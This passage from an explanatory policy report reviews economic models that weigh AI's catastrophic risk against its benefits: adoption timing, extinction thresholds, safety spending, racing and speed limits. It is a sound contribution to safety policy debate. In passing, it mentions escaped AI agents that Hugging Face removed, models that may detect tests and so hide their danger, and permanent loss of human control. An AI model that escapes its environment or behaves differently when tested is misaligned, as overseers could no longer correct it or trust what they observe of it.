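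Abiri also argues that a country's own careless companies can harm it as easily as foreign ones can. A pathogen that originated in the United States would infect Americans whichever country was ahead. This shows that winning the race would not be enough to make the United States safe, though it doesn't show that the country should accept second place.

### Strengthening defenses instead

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare for dangerous AI abilities than try to contain them. In their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommended resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

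Their main example is computer security. Early internet worms spread so fast that teenagers could bring down major websites. Software companies learned to repair flaws faster, paid people to report them and tested their products automatically, while governments left computers unrestricted. Some of the testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and criminals could download them too. Defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems.

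Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the same thing to happen by itself with AI. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted tests of the systems at schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which are poorly defended. Against biological attacks, they recommend checking orders for custom DNA, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, whereas export controls and model licenses could fail suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

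They accept that restricting access to a new model may help for a short time, and that well-run tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. So they disagree with moderate regulation less than the essay's title suggests. A head start for defenders, like the one Anthropic gave with Mythos Preview, is both a restriction on release and a way to build resilience.

Resilience is best suited to misuse that people can survive. Good security would also help against escaped agents, as Hugging Face showed when it shut out the ones that remained on its systems. But resilience depends partly on recovery, and nobody can recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control, so defenses against those dangers would have to work the first time. One such defense might be monitoring an AI company's internal models, which the company would experience as regulation.

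Building resilience also restricts people. A DNA supplier that must check its customers loses some freedom, as does a biologist who waits longer for an order. These restrictions affect more people than a frontier law would, though usually less severely. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government has done little to build resilience so far. This work requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order.

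## How should catastrophic risk be weighed against the benefits of AI?

Several economists and a philosopher have calculated how large a risk of catastrophe the benefits of AI could justify. Their limits range from about 1% to almost 100%. Most of that spread comes from different assumptions about whether people can undo a mistake, how much they value extra wealth and longer lives, and whose lives count, and little of it comes from different views of AI.

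### When should a sector adopt a dangerous technology?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which AI can raise output in every sector but may also bring a disaster. By a disaster they mean that AI turns out to have harmful uses in many sectors. Some of the sectors already using it would then be unable to go back to older technology. A planner who cares about total output minus total damage should let a sector adopt AI only if:

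αQN − QO > μλη[QO/(ρ − gO) − (α − δ)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the sector's gain this year, and the right side is its expected loss from a disaster. The last column gives values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| QO, QN | Quality of the old technology and of AI | 1 and 1.2 |
| α | How well AI suits the sector | 1 |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, per unit of AI quality | 2 |
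| gO, gN | Yearly growth in the quality of each technology | 0.01 and 0.03 |
| ρ | Discount rate, by which later years count for less | 0.05 |
| μ | Current probability that a disaster is coming at all | 0.2 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 0.1 |
| η | Chance that the sector cannot go back | 0.5 or 0.1 |

The gain is 1.2 − 1, or 0.2. A sector that gets stuck after a disaster permanently loses the old technology's output, a discounted loss of 1/0.04, or 25. It also suffers damage that exceeds AI's output by 1.2 in the first year and then grows, which adds a discounted loss of 1.2/0.02, or 60. The disaster has about a 2% chance of happening this year, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 85 × η, or 1.7η.

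If there is a 50% chance that the sector can't go back, the expected loss is 0.85, more than four times the gain, and the sector should wait. If the chance is only 10%, the expected loss is 0.17 and the sector should adopt AI. AI is equally useful and equally dangerous in both cases, so only the chance of irreversibility changes the decision. The break-even chance is about 12%. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that the chance of being unable to go back might be high in secondary schools, which may find it impossible to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

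Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In the example with an even chance of getting stuck, the sector should adopt AI after a little over nine years. By then the probability of a disaster has fallen from 20% to about 9%, and AI's advantage over the old technology has grown. In their own illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman find that AI should spread through the whole economy over about 40 years.

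That figure rises to almost 60 years if AI improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with AI's abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also makes the distant benefits so large that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In the worked example with a one-in-ten chance of getting stuck, increasing AI's growth from 3% to 4% a year raises the expected loss from 0.17 to 0.29, which makes adopting AI a mistake. The result would be weaker if better AI also helped people prevent the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if rules or other measures stopped misuse.

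Companies will adopt AI too early if other people bear part of the damage. Suppose the chance of getting stuck is 30% and a company would bear half of the damage. Its expected loss is 0.15, so it adopts AI, although the expected loss to society is 0.51. A tax of 0.36 on using AI would make the company face the full loss. But the government would need a different tax for each sector, and it rarely knows the damage that precisely. It would be simpler to keep AI out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until people have had time to learn more. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, under their assumptions, some rule of this kind always does better than no regulation.

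### Can people learn about harm without using AI?

In that model, people learn by waiting, even if nobody uses AI. Gans calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that people learn only by using AI, which favors adopting it early as long as people can stop using it.

If adopters can't stop using AI once they start, the best course may be to adopt it at first in only part of the economy. For example, a use of AI might bring a benefit of 1 a year and have a 20% chance of also doing damage of 4 a year. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering the harm in the first year equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Over two years, adopting it everywhere at once gives an expected net benefit of 0.4. Waiting a year gives only 0.2, because nobody learns whether it is harmful during the wait. Adopting it in two thirds of the economy first gives 0.47, since people will probably discover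 any harm while the remaining third can still avoid it.

People can learn about AI's dangers from accidents or by waiting, but neither works well for a catastrophe. An accident that ended human control would reveal the danger too late for people to act on it. Waiting provides weak evidence because developers keep replacing their models, and a year without a disaster shows little about the next year's model. Acemoglu and Lensman instead treat the danger as one unknown fact about AI, so they count every such year as reassuring. If models can also detect tests, people may learn much less from nine years of waiting than the formula implies.

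*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares rules for choosing between two versions of a new technology when nobody knows which is harmful. In most of the scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than imposing restrictions in advance. But the model assumes that companies can switch freely to the other version once harm appears, so the finding doesn't apply to a catastrophe after which nobody can switch.

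### How much is extra wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. Jones treats extinction as a finite loss, unlike Taleb and colleagues, who treated ruin as an infinite one, and bases its size on how much Americans pay to reduce their own risk of death. By that measure, a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

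Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Running it for one more year costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and gains 10%, so the extra year is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but the example shows that a small change in an unknown number can reverse the answer.

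Even at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should eventually stop running AI, because life becomes more valuable relative to extra income as people get richer. How soon depends on a measure of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. People should then run AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of about 4%.

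Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction when people start using AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited income at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is exactly 1, unlimited income would justify any risk short of certain extinction, but it adds little in the lower two rows. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than the average American's is now. Longer life matters much more, because people don't tire of extra years as quickly as they tire of extra income, and halving the death rate would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on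 medical advances, and a government that doubts AI will greatly extend life should use the first column.

Concern for future generations lowers these limits if AI brings only wealth, but can raise them if AI also lengthens lives. When γ is 3, for example, giving later years more weight lowers the limit for unlimited income from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if the same number of people were born every year forever and AI doubled their lifespans, the total number of years lived would double. Someone who gave every future year equal weight would then accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

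This result assumes that people who reject the gamble never get longer lives any other way. If they could wait a century and then double their lifespans safely, the loss from waiting would be tiny compared with all the generations to come. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further, but leaves this option out of the calculation. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and does consider pauses. A correction in August 2025 revealed that an error in the code had hidden some cases where a pause was the best choice.

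### How much should society spend on reducing the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI's development as given and considers how much to spend on safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those infected. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000.

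How much to spend depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output, or about $13,000 a person, every year for the decade. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best level of spending still averaged above 8% of output, and it was at least 1% for most combinations. These figures exclude any benefit to future generations.

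The model sets no limit on how fast a field can put new money to good use, yet it is hard to imagine AI safety research absorbing a sixth of the American economy. Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of this research removes, and if the research is ineffective and the risk is low, the best amount to spend is zero. The finding that spending 1% is usually worthwhile is more believable than the 15.8% figure because it holds across a much wider range of guesses.

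### Would people alive today gain from haste?

Bostrom, the philosopher who made "existential risk" a technical term, also gives a very high limit. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of diseases that a superintelligent AI might learn to cure, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

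On average, people now alive have about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the risk would have to be below 33%.

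Discounting matters just as much. Bostrom's later calculations usually assume that people value each year of life about 3% less than the year before. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth less than twice one of 40 years, and the limit in the simple comparison falls from 97% to about 44%. So the 97% applies only to people who expect AI to stop ageing and who value being alive in the year 3000 as much as being alive next year.

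It also compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, a choice few people are asking about. If people can wait, they should compare the lives lost during the wait with the safety gained. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year. If the risk from AI is 20%, waiting another year raises life expectancy only if research lowers the risk to about 18%. If the risk is 5%, research would have to cut it almost in half. So waiting is worth more when AI is more dangerous, provided that safety research is making progress.

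In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the needed improvements come soon, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects research to go fastest once people can examine the finished system directly. He therefore favors moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely, with the length of the pause depending on the results of safety tests. If medicine greatly reduced deaths from ageing before then, a much longer delay could be justified.

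Delay would also harm some people more than others. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not live through a ten-year pause, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

A real pause could also go wrong in ways the models leave out. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push development into secret military projects. If chips kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively when the pause ended. For these reasons, Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. A preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

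### Consent and people who are not yet born

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless despite these warnings. Bostrom put off a planned second analysis that would include future generations, and said it might never appear. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for choosing what to publish first, because politicians may treat the published half as a guide to policy.

The new calculation leaves out future people, which greatly changes the answer. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk, because so many lives lie in the future. The new calculation would also have justified a terrible gamble in the past. People in an age of plague and famine might have had 20 years left on average. By the same arithmetic, they should have accepted a 98% risk of extinction for a chance at 1,400 years, even though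 losing would have meant that nobody alive today was ever born.

This can disturb even people who don't care about distant generations in the abstract, since many want their grandchildren and their culture to outlast them. Bostrom discusses concern for others only when they are already alive, and he concludes that it mostly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. Häggström objects that he cares about people who are not yet born, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a randomly chosen 10% of people. Jones makes the same assumption and notes that many people would disagree.

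Häggström's other main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. This weakens the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. A company that launched superintelligence would be risking the lives of eight billion people, most of whom had never heard of the technology. Häggström guesses that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is at least as plausible as the assumption that they would accept a 97% risk.

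He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's would amount to a ban. No institution could hold such a vote, and a majority would still be imposing the risk on everyone who voted against it. A pause also imposes harm without consent, since people who die of cancer during it did not agree to it. But a pause leaves most people alive to change their minds and a failed launch would not, which is a good reason to require more agreement for a launch than for a pause.

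### How much safety does a delay buy?

All these arguments for waiting depend on people using the time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies how productive that time would have to be. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and researching safety. The catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control, can happen as AI advances from doing all of a company's programming to beating top experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, this advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

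In this scenario, a government promises to limit the risk in any one month. It also promises to keep development from falling more than 12 months behind, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up. Gan then asks whether the government can keep both promises.

By the end, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. Gan's central assumption is that each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety, or about 17 months in total. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay. If safety research were only half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and no rule could meet both the monthly limit and the limit on delay. Meeting both is possible only if productivity is at least 57% of the value Gan assumes.

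Gan proposes that the company spend a year researching only safety, then follow its original development schedule one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so building stronger models takes one eighth of the total instead of half. The rest goes to safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, and at that level it reduces the risk of catastrophe to 8%.

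Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they would lose only 13% of the value of the company's services, because AI becomes much more useful later. Still, a hospital or business that depended on those services might not survive 30 months without them. If safety research were as productive as assumed, a less drastic version with seven and a half months of preparation would reduce the loss to 4.1%.

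Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% is a large improvement, but whether 8% is acceptable depends on what AI offers. If the catastrophe counts as extinction, 8% is above Jones's limit for someone with a γ of 2 who expects only faster growth, but well below the limit if that person also expects AI to halve the death rate. Such a policy might not achieve 8% in practice, because Gan's inputs are judgements and nobody knows how productive safety research is.

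Gan puts the long period of safety work at the beginning, while Bostrom would pause near the end. Gan assumes in the main scenario that lessons from early models fully protect people from later ones. Bostrom assumes that researchers learn most from the finished system. If early lessons go out of date quickly, a year of preparation protects people less than Gan calculates. But a late pause can't prevent an accident that happens before it starts, and in Gan's scenario three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. A government unsure which view is right could divide the delay between early safety research and a required stop before the most capable systems go into use.

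### Racing and speed limits

Those calculations assume that the company obeys. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), examines why companies would not slow down by themselves. Each one gains from reaching the next stage first but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's model, three competing companies finish the dangerous period in 18 months. If one rule bound them all, the pace that best served their combined interests would take 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

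This slower pace doesn't depend on the companies caring about the public, because Gan counts only their own losses. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, since its rivals would slow only partly in response. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no limit on speed, would reduce the risk only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the audits that AI companies agreed to with the White House in September 2026 not to slow the race.

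The 69-month pace is more than four years slower than racing, but Gan's other paper allows only one year before a foreign rival catches up. A rule for American companies could therefore achieve only part of the slower pace's benefit unless other countries joined it. The numbers also depend on the assumption that competition is strong enough to explain the current pace. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce that pace.

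Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider what kind of rule a regulator should use when a company knows more than it does. They allow for learning about the technology both by using it and by waiting. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up its technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with the information it has, and raises it or keeps it in place as evidence comes in.

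A company may go more slowly than the cap. In the model it does so only for a good reason, such as private evidence of danger, so society benefits from what the company knows. The cap stops a company that wants to go faster because others would bear the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however strongly it prefers risk. The cap is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to keep later, so companies have no reason to expect the regulator to back down.

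Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a simpler kind of speed limit. An adaptive version would lengthen the wait after a failed safety test and shorten it after good results. But the proof doesn't show how long the wait should be. A poorly informed regulator would set a poor limit, even if it had no better rule available. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume perfect enforcement, which would require officials to know what a company is doing with its unreleased models.

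### Who bears the harm that AI already does?

The models differ in whose welfare counts and in what people gain by waiting:

| Model | Whose welfare counts | What delay buys | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Society as a whole, through total output minus damage | Knowledge of whether a disaster is coming | Learning through use |
| Gans | Society as a whole | Nothing, if people learn only through use | Harm that ends the chance to learn |
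| Jones, on growth | Everyone, with an adjustable weight on the future | Not considered | Safety research that lowers the risk |
| Bostrom | People alive today | Safer AI, at the price of deaths during the wait | Future people and consent |
| Gan, on risk ceilings | Customers, with risk reported separately | Safety research | Whether companies obey and how rivals react |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Society, as the regulator sees it | Information, and time to reduce the harm | How to measure and enforce the limit |

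None of these models accounts for identifiable victims. Acemoglu and Lensman subtract damage from output, so a large enough gain for some people cancels a loss for others. Suppose a system for detecting benefit fraud saves taxpayers €100 million a year and wrongly takes €60 million from poor families. Their planner would count a gain of €40 million. A planner who weighted poor families' losses three times as heavily as taxpayers' savings would count a loss of €80 million. Choosing the weight is a moral judgement, and so is leaving it out, because that amounts to setting it at one.

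Bostrom gives extra weight to the worst off and concludes that they should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Jones expects poor people to accept more risk in return for much higher living standards. Both arguments depend on the benefits reaching poor people. In Jones's model, everyone gets the average level of consumption. If most of the new wealth went to the owners of AI companies, a poor family would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else and get little in return. The more unequally a country expects to share the gains, the less risk it should accept on behalf of its poorest people.

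Delay also helps different victims depending on what a government delays. Slowing the most advanced models would not have helped the Dutch families. Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to keep AI out of the most harmful uses until people know more about them could have protected the families, if officials had recognized fraud checks as one of those uses. Gan's policy would cut off chatbots for 30 months, which would prevent some harm to vulnerable users, but Gan's model omits this gain because it counts every service to a customer purely as a benefit.

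Adding up gains and losses is easier to defend when the people who gain compensate the people who lose. In these models, nobody has to pay that compensation. The Dutch state compensated its victims only after years of denial, and the money came from taxpayers. A government could require companies and agencies to pay into a compensation fund before they use AI for decisions about benefits, jobs or credit. If the savings from a system were too small to cover its contribution, that would be a good reason not to use it.
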